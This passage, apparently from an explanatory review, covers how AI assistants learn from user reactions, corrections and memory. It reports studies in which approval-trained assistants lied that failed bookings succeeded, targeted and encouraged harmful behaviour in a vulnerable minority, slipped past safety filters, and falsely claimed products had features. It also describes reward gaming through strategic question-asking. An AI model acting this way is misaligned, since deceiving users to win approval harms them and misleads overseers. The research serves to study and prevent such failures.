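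Version 2 was trained on labels from a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, and its training data included invented hard cases such as sarcasm. Kongsilp also made the customers more realistic, so some gave up politely or moved on without comment. One customer asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The assistant bought nothing, but the customer thanked it warmly and left, and version 2 gave the attempt the top score with 92% confidence.

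In three of the five trials, the assistant learned from one to three such farewells on the first night. By the next day its scores had dropped to between 0 and 3, and they never recovered. The bad lessons taught the assistant to stop buying, so it failed more often, and customers' polite replies to those failures produced more bad lessons. At least 96% of all the lessons in these trials were failed attempts. In the other two trials, scores reached 55 and 57.

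Version 3 first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored it only if it was. The assistant therefore learned nothing from sarcasm, silence or thanks for its effort. Kongsilp tested versions 2 and 3 on the same 2,622 recorded reactions. Version 2 misread 15.8% of the reactions in which users gave up or complained politely as success, compared with 1.0% for version 3. However, version 3 recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for version 2.

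Four of the five trials with version 3 were between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the true-outcome trials. The fifth collapsed after learning, on the first night, from one user who politely gave up. The other four then fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, when they were no better than the self-judged trials. The true-outcome trials still averaged 62. Bad lessons don't obviously explain the decline, since only 2% to 10% of the lessons were failures. There were only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the true outcome, but nobody has shown that this scarcity caused the decline. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

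A larger reaction reader might not solve the politeness problem. Even Qwen3-32B misread half of the politely unhappy messages and half of the sarcastic ones as approval, although it had written them itself. Version 3's success is also somewhat weaker evidence because Kongsilp built it after seeing version 2 fail and put a near copy of the loafers customer's farewell in its labelling guide.

### How failures among the lessons build up

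Across 97 of the two-week WebShop trials, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that ordering the trials by share of failures exactly reverses their order by final score. Without the true-outcome trials, which all had no failures and high scores, the correlation across the remaining 72 was −0.61.

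Kongsilp calls the result partly circular, and a short calculation shows why. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed, a the share of successes the judge accepts, and f the share of failures it accepts. The share of failures among the lessons is then

(1 − s)f / [(1 − s)f + sa].

Suppose a judge accepts 45% of successes and 3% of failures, and the assistant learns from the attempts it accepts. If the assistant succeeds 60% of the time, about 4% of its lessons are failures. That share rises to 21% at a success rate of 20%, and to 77% at a success rate of 2%, although the judge is equally accurate throughout. A low score can therefore be a cause of bad lessons as well as a result of them, and the correlation can't separate the two effects.

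The first night is a cleaner test, because every trial starts with about the same skill. In seven of the 20 WebShop trials with a reaction reader, the assistant learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those trials collapsed. Of the other thirteen, twelve ended at 28 or higher, and one, in which the assistant never learned anything, ended at 6. These trials had at most six lessons on the first night, so one failure could be a large part of the training. A developer could reduce this risk by checking the early lessons by hand, when there are few of them and each matters most.

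### Thanks from customers who cannot see the result

WebShop's simulated customers always knew whether the purchase was right. To see what happens when customers don't know whether the assistant succeeded, Kongsilp moved it to τ²-bench, a customer-service test with airline, retail and telecom tasks. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the customer. Success depended on the final state of a database that the customer never saw.

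Version 3 interpreted these customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of what the assistant learned was still wrong. The customers sincerely thanked the agent after it had used the wrong payment method, broken a rule or missed a detail. They didn't know about these errors, so no method of interpreting their reactions could have revealed them. One customer had asked to cancel all upcoming flights and ended with "That is all I needed", although the agent had not completed the task.

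The table shows the share of exam tasks that the larger Qwen3 model completed at the start and after 30 days, averaged over three trials per judge. The model practised only on airline and retail tasks.

| Judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Lessons that were true successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 100% |
| Reaction reader, version 3 | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 20% |

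Thanks can be misleading in the airline tasks. In conversations recorded before any training, the reaction reader accepted 6% of the successful ones and 30% of the failed ones. Kongsilp notes that the right answer in some of these tasks is to refuse the request. A customer is probably less grateful for a correct refusal than for a favour that breaks the rules, so training on gratitude could teach an agent to break them.

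Learning from true outcomes also had a drawback here, because performance on telecom tasks fell sharply even though none of the lessons were wrong. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often. A developer therefore has to check the mix of lessons as well as their accuracy. The retail changes are small enough to be noise, and Kongsilp ran no trial without learning on this test, so the declines are measured only against each trial's own starting point.

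Every customer in the study was simulated, and Kongsilp, the study's only author, wrote the ones in WebShop. Most conditions had three to five trials. Larger models may judge themselves better, and real people may be more or less polite than the simulated customers. The data and code are public, so other researchers can check the results. The finding about invisible outcomes probably applies most widely, because it doesn't depend on the model's size.

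### Assistants that learn to win approval

The customers in these trials misled the assistant because they were polite or lacked information. An assistant can also learn to mislead its users to win their approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training. The same model played the users and rated the assistant's replies, except in one of the four settings, where another model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the assistant with KTO, a method that needs only a good or bad label for each reply, then collected new conversations with it.

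In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In a therapy-like setting, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded encouragement.

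Even when only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy-like setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This problem is hard to find because a random check of 500 conversations would include only about ten with such users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference between this assistant and the original model.

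The safeguards only partly worked. Williams and colleagues mixed general safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but harmful behaviour in the therapy-like setting hardly fell. The model's scores on safety tests improved anyway, which could give a developer false confidence. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about completed bookings, but it more often discouraged users from booking, and the filter missed that.

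The researchers chose four settings in which they expected harm, and they describe one as unrealistic. Developers therefore can't use the results to estimate how many real users would reward harmful behaviour. The researchers cite related evidence from Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on real people's ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

Later evidence supports parts of the account. Kongsilp's trials show that customers may approve of unfinished work even when nobody has trained the agent to deceive them, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that was too flattering. Neither case tests whether a deployed assistant singles out a vulnerable minority.

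### Feedback in real chat logs

Real conversations contain plenty of feedback, but it is hard to use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of chats. WildChat comes from people who received free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare models. In 30 of 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, the user's second message contained feedback. Most feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

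Praise was also a poor guide to quality. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. Feedback was also difficult to recognise. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that people had labelled as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

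Liu and colleagues then compared several ways of training on these logs. In one, they used KTO to encourage answers that users had praised and discourage the ones users had criticised. In others, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the criticised answers, with or without seeing the complaint. As a control, it rewrote randomly chosen answers. The table shows the results for Vicuna-7B, an older open model, trained on WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers on both.

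| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Praise and criticism only (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Random answers, rewritten | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Including the complaint gave the best result on MT-Bench's short questions and the worst on WildBench's long ones. The researchers suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that a model trained on complaints learns to guess at unspoken wishes instead of following the instructions. Mistral-7B, the other model they trained, also did best on MT-Bench and worse on WildBench when the WildChat rewrites used the complaint. On WildBench, rewriting random answers worked at least as well as rewriting criticised ones in all four comparisons, so the users' reactions did not help choose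 which answers to improve.

The complaints in the logs were about other models' answers, and those models may have made different mistakes from the two being trained. These results therefore don't show that feedback is useless to the assistant that receives it.

### Gains from feedback by real people

Two experiments with paid participants had better results. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) used a game in which a person and a software agent collect matching cards in a shared 3D world. The person typed instructions, watched the agent carry them out, and could press a "good" or "bad" button at any time.

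The buttons produced a messy signal, because people pressed them late or not at all. Suhr and Artzi assumed a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and added up the good and bad presses for each action. An action received a reward of +1 if its total was positive and −1 if it was negative. Only 63% of actions received a reward this way. People often wait to see where a movement leads, so they also gave unrewarded actions the reward of a later one, up to eight actions ahead. This raised the share to 82%. Suhr and Artzi checked 100 instructions by hand and found that about 7% of the rewards were wrong.

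The share of instructions the agent carried out correctly rose by 15.4 percentage points over eleven rounds of play and retraining. The researchers brought back the first version of the agent at the end to find out how much of this gain came from players learning to give better instructions. The players' learning explained only part of the gain.

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) tested learning without feedback buttons. A person described three to five abstract shapes out of ten, and IDEFICS2-8B, a model that handles text and images, had to select exactly those. If it chose wrongly, the person would usually object or rephrase the description. An unmodified copy of the same model later read these messages and labelled each action good or bad. This worked even while the model was bad at the game, because recognising "no, undo that" as an objection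 is much easier than recognising a shape from a description.

The success rate rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds. When the researchers put the original model back into the final round, it succeeded 33% of the time, so people adapting to the model explained almost none of the gain. Human pairs succeeded every time. The best version trained only on approved actions, and versions that also trained on rejections did worse. A rejection rules out one choice among many without identifying the right one.

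Several conditions made this feedback more reliable. The players saw the agent's moves or selections immediately, so they were unlikely to thank it politely without knowing whether it had done well. They also needed the agent to succeed at the game, so they had reason to object when it failed. Their messages were easy to interpret. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, human annotators judged that over 90% of the actions labelled as good had drawn a positive or neutral reaction. The feedback also concerned the current agent's own mistakes, unlike the complaints in public chat logs.

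The training schedule may have helped too. After each round, Suhr and Artzi retrained the agent from scratch on all the data so far, including examples of people playing together. Chen and colleagues did the same for most versions. With KTO, they continued from the previous checkpoint instead, and one of those versions deteriorated and began to produce invalid commands. Kongsilp's assistant also trained each night on top of its earlier training. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the training schedule as the cause, but periodically retraining from a clean starting point would limit how much damage from one round affects later ones.

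Both experiments tested one narrow game with paid players. Chen and colleagues expect that their model lost some of its other abilities as it specialised. Help desk customers also often can't check the result, and the players' ability to do so was probably the condition that mattered most. A shop could still train on reactions to things customers can see, such as a wrong size, and use its order records to judge refunds.

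### Limiting what each lesson changes

Even accurate feedback can do damage if the assistant applies it too widely. To address this, the selective updating method that Li and colleagues published in August 2026 uses the division into Fix, Spec and Null described earlier, and only Fix parts change the default answer.

A Qwen3-8B model sorted the parts of WildFB, a set of real feedback drawn from WildChat, and labeled 19% of them Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null. If these labels are right, a system that turned every remark into a general habit would be wrong about four times in five, because only the Fix parts call for one. This may be one reason training on complaints hurt the models Liu and colleagues tested.

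To train the default answer, Li and colleagues compare three sets of predictions for each next piece of text in a logged reply: p_G from the model in training, p_H from the original model when it can see the Fix parts, and p_B from the original model without them. Training minimises

KL(p_G ‖ p_H) + λ KL(p_G ‖ p_B),

where KL measures how far one set of predictions is from another. The first term teaches the model to answer as if it had already received the correction. The second, weighted by λ, keeps it close to its earlier behaviour.

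The second adapter, which handles optional refinements, also has to learn when to leave an answer unchanged. When the researchers removed the training examples of this, another model, Ministral3-14B, fell from 69.7% to 57.6% on an instruction-following test, below the 65.9% it scored without any of this training.

With simulated feedback, the full method raised the average score on new requests from 49.2 to 55.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 49.8 to 53.2 for Ministral3-14B. None of the competing memory or training methods improved either average by more than half a point. With 15,000 pieces of real feedback, Ministral3-14B improved by 3.8 points at following instructions, but on new user requests its win rate against the original logged answers rose by only about one point.

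The difference probably reflects the quality of the feedback. An AI annotator judged the first feedback on a task to be relevant, correct, specific and usable in 97.0% of the simulated cases and 50.4% of the real ones. Experiments with simulated users can therefore make learning from feedback look easier than it is. Li and colleagues tested only two rounds of updates, so their results don't rule out the slow decline that Kongsilp observed over two months.

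Dong and colleagues limit what enters the weights in a different way, by training on general notes rather than records of play. They published their method, online experiential learning, in March 2026 and tested it on two grid games, where unreliable users were not a problem. In the box-sliding game, a model with four billion weights won 7.5% of games at first. It won 10.9% when it could see raw records of earlier games, but only 7.8% after training on those records. It won 18.2% when it could see its own notes, and 21.4% after training on them.

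The notes also had to suit the model. On the frozen lake, a smaller model started at 7.3% and reached 31.1% after training on notes from its own games. It reached only 22.7% with notes from a larger model, possibly because they described strategies it could not carry out. For a shop, this suggests turning a month of conversations into a few tested rules before any training, although notes based on wrong outcomes make poor lessons.

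### Effects on safety behaviour

Both methods try to protect the model's other abilities. To check this, both groups of researchers tested instruction following, and Li and colleagues also tested knowledge. But an assistant could get worse at refusing dangerous requests while those scores stay the same. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that further training can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the new examples are harmless. So a shop that trains its assistant only on polite, correct conversations about refunds can't assume the assistant will still refuse dangerous requests as reliably as before.

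The experiments on skills make this kind of side effect plausible. On τ²-bench, the assistant got worse at telecom tasks while learning correct lessons about airlines and shops. Dong and colleagues reduced forgetting by training a model on its own replies, but a developer would have to test directly whether this also protects refusals.

In Williams and colleagues' experiment, mixing safety examples into the training data, a common precaution, improved test scores more than behaviour. Developers should therefore test each update on both a fixed set of requests the assistant ought to refuse and a sample of the conversations it has been learning from, since behaviour aimed at a few users may appear only in those conversations. Users can also reward harmful answers on purpose, so Chen and colleagues recommend checking the quality of feedback before training on it.

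## Controlled experiments on asking for corrections after the task

A complaint shows that something went wrong, but often doesn't show what the assistant should have done instead. The assistant can ask the user as soon as it finishes the task, or it can send a deferred query after the user has seen how things turned out. It can also infer the correction from what the user does with the result, without asking.

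Suppose the shop's bookkeeper has an assistant that sorts invoices, and it files the first invoice from a new courier under "postage". The assistant could ask her straight away whether that category is right, or wait to ask until she has checked the month's accounts. It could also watch whether she moves the invoice to "transport", which takes her no extra time. But she might move it for a reason that applies only to that invoice, or leave it because she hasn't noticed it.

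### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking if it is likely to save more time than it takes. Let p be the chance that the assistant made an error, n the number of times the same situation will come up again, and c the cost of each repeated error. Without a correction, the expected cost of future errors is p × n × c. A usable answer, meaning one that arrives and is right, prevents that cost. If u is the chance of getting one and q is the cost of the question, the assistant should ask when

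p × n × c × u > q.

Suppose the chance of an error is 0.2, the courier will send ten more invoices, and each misfiled one takes up 5 minutes of the bookkeeper's time. Users answer 40% of requests for corrections. If the assistant asks at once, 60% of the answers are right, so u, the chance of getting a right answer, is 0.24 and the expected saving is 2.4 minutes. If it waits for two more invoices, only eight remain, but 90% of answers are right because she has seen the accounts by then. This raises u to 0.36 and the expected saving to 2.88 minutes. If the question takes half a minute of her time, it is worth asking at either point, but waiting is slightly better.

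This calculation assumes that wrong answers do no harm. But the assistant filed the invoice correctly with probability 0.8, and in that case a wrong answer creates a new error that comes back with every invoice. Let r be the share of questions that users answer and a the share of answers that are right. If the assistant acts on every answer, each future invoice gains p × a from right answers and loses (1 − p)(1 − a) through wrong ones. The difference simplifies to p + a − 1, so the rule becomes

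r × n × c × (p + a − 1) > q.

| Minutes | Asked at once | Asked after two more invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by right answers | 2.40 | 2.88 |
| Lost through wrong answers | 6.40 | 1.28 |
| Cost of the question | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Net result | −4.50 | +1.10 |

The immediate question now does more harm than good. The expression p + a − 1 is positive only if users' answers are right more often than the assistant is, and here the assistant is right 80% of the time. With these numbers, the immediate question does more good than harm only if the chance of an error is above 42.5%, while for the later question the threshold is about 13%. A developer can reduce the harm by checking users' answers against other records before the assistant acts on them.

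The numbers are invented, and a delay could change several of them. If the bookkeeper no longer remembers what the courier delivered, her answers become less reliable, and asking later stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 83% of them are right. She may also be less willing to answer about old work, but asking later is still worthwhile as long as users answer more than 12.5% of the time. If mainly unhappy users answer, their answers will help to find errors but make errors look more common than they are.

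Question fatigue also reduces the gain from asking. In the later case, each answer is worth 4 minutes on average. Suppose one more question makes the bookkeeper slightly less patient, so that she answers 39% of the next 20 questions instead of 40%. That loses another 0.8 minutes, more than the question itself takes, and reduces the net gain from 1.1 minutes to 0.3. An assistant that asks about everything could therefore lose most of the benefit of asking.

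Waiting until the end of the task to ask for corrections also lets errors happen. That is acceptable for a misfiled invoice, but if the assistant is about to pay an invoice twice, it should ask first.

### Feedback after the outcome is known

The case for waiting depends on people answering more accurately once they can see the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea using reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a training method in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback.

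They distinguish between two ways of valuing a conversation. Let U(s) be how well things turn out for the user if the true state of the world is s, for example if the television she bought does or doesn't have the resolution she needs. After the conversation she has some state of mind z, which leads her to believe in different possible states with probabilities b(s | z). Immediate feedback reflects the foresight value,

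E[U(s)], with s drawn from b(s | z).

The assistant can raise this value by giving better advice or by making her too optimistic. The hindsight value is the same average, but with s drawn from a model of the world that is not given the conversation. The assistant can still influence what she buys, but not whether the product suits her. Even an inaccurate simulation therefore gives the assistant no reason to mislead her about the product.

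Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and compared pairs of conversations to produce the training feedback. The researchers scored each purchase separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

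When Llama-2-7B, a small model, was trained on immediate feedback, its satisfaction ratings rose but the average purchase score fell below zero. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When it was trained on hindsight feedback, both ratings and purchase scores rose.

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a product requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

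| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Their first ratings of that chatbot did not correlate significantly with their purchase scores, while their first ratings of the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback did. Waiting to ask for feedback is therefore most useful when the user knows only what the assistant has said, as with the customers in Kongsilp's trials who thanked the agent for unfinished work.

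The benefits of hindsight feedback also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on hindsight feedback 0.50, and the version trained on immediate feedback 0.43. The researchers had trained both versions only on shopping conversations.

The human study tested the effect of seeing an outcome, but not of time passing. Participants learned the outcome during the same session, so they had no chance to forget the conversation or ignore a later message. They also had assigned requirements and chose from a few fixed questions. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not report that the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. A real shop would also miss these cases if it only asked customers who had received a parcel.

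For purchases that customers can check, the shop could send its question a few days after delivery and show the original request beside it. Returns are also useful evidence because customers make them for their own reasons, without being asked. But the shop would still need to ask why, since a customer may return a suitable product.

### Assistants that choose when to ask

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), who found that the timing of an interruption affects the outcome of a task, and Mark and colleagues (2008), who measured the burden of recovering from badly timed interruptions. The paper treats asking a question as a value-of-information problem, in which the assistant weighs the drawbacks of asking against the benefit of being less uncertain. Such theories predict that timing matters, but according to the paper, earlier frameworks for language-model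 agents did not measure how much.

Most recent experiments deal with questions during a task, when the assistant needs information to finish it. They are still relevant to deferred queries because the user has to spend attention in both cases. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measure that attention as

A = Σ [1 + e(q) + w(q)],

where the sum covers every optional question q. The term e(q) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how hard the question is to read and answer. The term w(q), also from 0 to 1, measures how avoidable it is. A question has low avoidability if the answer is missing from the conversation, the assistant's tools cannot find it, the task requires it, and the user can supply it. Each question therefore costs between 1 and 3 units. A language model gave the scores, and the researchers compared the results with human judgments. When two conversations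 contained the same number of questions, people agreed with the measure 75% of the time about which one took more effort.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight language models on customer service and shopping tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. With no limit on questions, the assistants asked an average of 2.84 per conversation. The table shows average results on scales from 0 to 100; the rows with a limit combine results for limits of one, two and three questions.

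| Method | Task score | Attention cost | Value of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 | 65.7 |
| Ask only if the estimated benefit exceeds a threshold | 47.4 | 30.7 | 58.6 |
| Limit of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 | 69.4 |
| The same limit, with each question checked against memory | 43.9 | 12.0 | 71.7 |

A fixed limit on questions more than halved the demand on users' attention and reduced the task score by less than five points. The method that estimated the benefit of each question is closest to the rule above, but it did not reduce the demand on attention, possibly because its estimates were inaccurate. Hancock and colleagues' chatbot had a similar problem, since its uncertainty did not reliably predict its mistakes. Until assistants can estimate p reliably, a simple limit on questions may work better than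 a precise calculation.

Checking questions against memory made them slightly better. Before the assistant asked a question, a second call to the same model compared it with the user's earlier answers and recent findings from the tools, then approved it, replaced it with a clearer one or blocked it. Without the memory, this review lowered both the task score and the judged value of the questions at equal cost. An assistant that sends deferred queries has even more reason to keep track of earlier answers, because users may be annoyed if it asks for something they told it months ago.

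Developers can also train an assistant to ask better questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes CIGAsk, a method that trains a model in conversations with a simulated user who knows the true intent. For each clarification, a separate frozen model predicts the right answer with the clarification in the conversation and again with it removed. The assistant receives credit for how much the clarification improves the prediction. It also receives a bonus for asking about ambiguous requests, but none for not asking when a request is clear. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) adds a separate component that asks only when the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and help the agent use its tools. In one retail example, it asks a question after a tool call fails because information is missing.

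Developers need to be careful when rewarding assistants for asking questions, because a coding assistant trained on live feedback learned to ask them to avoid penalties. CIGAsk's comparison could also help evaluate questions deferred until after the task. A developer could rerun similar tasks with and without the user's answer, and stop asking questions whose answers never change the result. But simulated users don't get tired of questions, so these experiments can't measure how many questions real people will tolerate.

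### Early systems that stored corrections

A correction is only worth the user's time if the assistant applies it in later tasks. Researchers built systems that did this without retraining several years before current assistants. *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) used a model that wrote step-by-step plans for everyday goals. If a plan for visiting the zoo allowed driving before getting into the car, a user could write, "Get in a car before driving". A second model turned this general advice into a specific change to the plan, and the system stored the advice for similar plans.

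When the second model received the right advice, it produced exactly the expected change in 38% of cases, compared with 3.5% for a model trained without advice. Reusing stored advice was harder. On 72 plans that the researchers adapted from earlier ones, the system made the expected change in 16.7% of cases, compared with 6.9% without advice and 22.2% when given the right advice directly. These scores understate performance because many changes had the right meaning but different wording.

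With irrelevant advice, the success rate fell to 3%, about the same as with no advice. This does not show that bad advice is harmless in general, because the plans already contained errors and there was little for bad advice to make worse. In the invoice example, the danger came from the 80% of cases in which the assistant was already right.

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system that let users correct the reasons behind its answers. When asked whether a magnet can attract a penny, it answered yes and showed the beliefs it had used. The user could add that a penny is made of copper and reject the claim that magnets attract copper. TeachMe stored both corrections. For each new question, it searched its memory for up to five relevant facts and tried to build an argument from each.

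With simulated corrections, the system's accuracy on new science questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% in one question set and from 73.6% to 75.9% in another. It stored facts only for the training questions it got wrong, but both results were within about one percentage point of its accuracy with facts for every training question.

Eight people from the researchers' own institute also taught the system about five science facts that it struggled with. After about 19 minutes of teaching, its average score on 26 related questions rose from 38% to 55%. Across all eight sessions, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. The net gain was about four right answers per teacher, or one for roughly every four and a half minutes of teaching. Teaching that takes this long is worthwhile only if the same facts keep coming up.

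The seven new errors show how stored corrections can make right answers wrong. In one case, the system correctly answered that salmon use gills to breathe, but then retrieved an irrelevant fact about animals navigating by magnetic patterns and changed its answer to penguins. The more common problem was that the search missed the right fact even though it was in the memory. This happened in 54% of the 50 wrong answers that Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined from the simulated test.

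### Corrections in a simulated bank

The July 2026 bank experiment described earlier is a modern version of this idea, with 97 tasks attempted four times each. Mistral Large started with an empty memory and reached 1.6 times its no-memory success rate when it learned from one-bit verdicts, and 2.6 times when it learned from corrections. An ordinary company would probably see smaller gains, because the experiment used error-free feedback and recurring tasks, and the researchers work for the memory system's maker.

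Tablan and colleagues let the assistant write to its memory only after feedback arrived, so that it wouldn't store mistakes made with confidence during the conversation. After a failure, the version that learned from corrections received the correct sequence of actions and a list of where its own differed. It then had to write a rule that copied the important details exactly, and the software rejected any rule that left them out.

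With corrections, the assistant completed 9 of the 97 tasks in the first round, 18 in the second, 16 in the third and 23 in the fourth. Late in the first round, it could already use rules from earlier tasks, but it did about as well in that round as it did without memory, when it completed 6. Corrections helped when the same situation returned, but there is little sign that they helped with other tasks. In the rule for asking, n should therefore count only repeats of the same situation.

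The benefit was also less stable than the overall gain suggests. With corrections, the assistant repeated a success in the next round 65% of the time, compared with 61% without any memory, because some tasks were easier than others. With one-bit verdicts, it solved fewer tasks than with corrections but repeated its successes 88% of the time.

A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, also improved with corrections, from 24.8% to 39.7%. The two models could use each other's memories. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts using the rules Claude had built up, compared with 17.0% using its own. A company could therefore keep its corrections when it changes models, but mistaken rules could carry over as well.

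### How stored corrections fade or become outdated

Results from one memory system and one kind of task may not carry over to others. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared three specialised memory systems with a plain search through old conversations. The test combined eleven datasets, including legal, academic and everyday tasks in two languages. A simulated user criticised the answers to training questions, and the researchers then measured performance on new questions.

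None of the specialised systems consistently beat plain search. On tasks with short requests and long answers, the model did best with no memory. Ai and colleagues suggest that these systems were built to store facts, such as a customer's address, and treat feedback as another fact. A remark like "your summary left out the court's reasoning" is about how to do a task, so the assistant has to work out when it applies. Some systems were also slow. MemoryOS usually took more than 17 seconds to store one case.

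A memory can also get worse as it grows. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, present AgingBench, which follows ten memory systems through 50 simulated conversations. It separates four kinds of decline:

- A memory that summarises or rewrites its contents can lose details.
- Similar entries can crowd out the right one, even when nothing has been lost.
- The assistant can give an old value after the user has changed it.
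- A change to the system, such as a new model, can remove facts that the memory used to hold.

The table shows results for six of the systems with gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI model, after 50 conversations. It leaves out the effect of changing models.

| Memory system | Facts missing from memory | Accuracy lost on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search through old conversations | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
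| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 18 points | 35% |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 points | 9% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Notes that the model repeatedly consolidates | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

Systems that kept everything lost no facts but often returned an outdated one. The consolidating system rarely gave old values, but it lost nearly all the facts that never changed. The model's own notes did well here, but with the weaker gpt-4o-mini they lost 76% of the facts and gave an old value half the time. In the worst case, replacing the model made a memory system lose an extra 64% of its stored facts. A developer therefore has to test the memory and the model together, and test them again after replacing either.

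To find the cause of a failure, Zhu and colleagues measure accuracy under three conditions. A₁ is the normal accuracy, A₂ is the accuracy when a perfect search supplies the relevant memory entries, and A₃ is the accuracy when the model sees the relevant parts of the original conversations. The difference A₂ − A₁ measures failures of search, A₃ − A₂ measures failures to store the right information, and 1 − A₃ measures failures to use it. If most errors come from search, asking the user for the same correction again will not help.

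These failures are hard for users to notice. As the number of similar entries grew, an assistant using plain search rarely said that it didn't know and increasingly gave another person's details. Accuracy was also lower when a task depended on a stored fact, such as writing an email to "my gym", than when the user asked for the fact directly. Most of the wrong replies looked complete, and the assistant asked for the missing information in only a minority of them.

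The benchmark used invented facts and conversations, so it can't show how quickly an assistant would lose corrections in a real shop. But even slow losses reduce the value of asking. Suppose each new invoice brings a 10% chance that the memory permanently loses the bookkeeper's answer. The answer then applies to about five of the remaining eight invoices on average, and the net gain from the later question falls from 1.1 minutes to about 0.5.

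### Revising or withdrawing a correction

A correction that is right when the user gives it can become wrong later. Suppose the bookkeeper tells the assistant in January to file courier invoices under "transport", and in April the shop's accountant introduces a new category called "deliveries". If the memory keeps both instructions, the assistant may follow the old one. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues warned in 2022 that stored facts could conflict because a user is inconsistent, a fact holds only in some contexts, or two users disagree.

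In the bank experiment's memory system, if two similar situations need different actions, the assistant can combine the two rules into one that states when each action applies, naming the rule being replaced. The assistant also rates the rules it has used, and these ratings affect how prominently the rules appear in later searches. Automatic processes remove old entries and try to settle contradictions.

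However, the experiment's instructions also protected corrections from change. The assistant labelled each one a "verified rule" and was not allowed to contradict or weaken it. If its experience suggested that a rule was wrong, it could only save a separate note about the conflict. Protecting corrections is sensible when they are all right, as in the experiment. If 10% of them were wrong, as in the later version of the invoice example, this protection would make the mistakes harder to remove.

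Zhang and colleagues' memory system would make corrections easier to revise. It stores every user reply word for word, and the assistant can add to these records but not rewrite them. A separate summary can change, and each of its entries links to the reply or tool result that supports it. The memory lasts for only one conversation, but a developer could use the same structure over months. When the accountant changes the categories, the assistant could mark the January reply as out of date, find every rule that came from it, and replace those rules together.

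The developer would also need to record who gave each correction, when, and which users or tasks it applies to. Without this record, a bookkeeper who withdraws her instruction might also remove one that a colleague still needs. Deleting the original note leaves in place any rules the system derived from it and anything the model learned from it in training.

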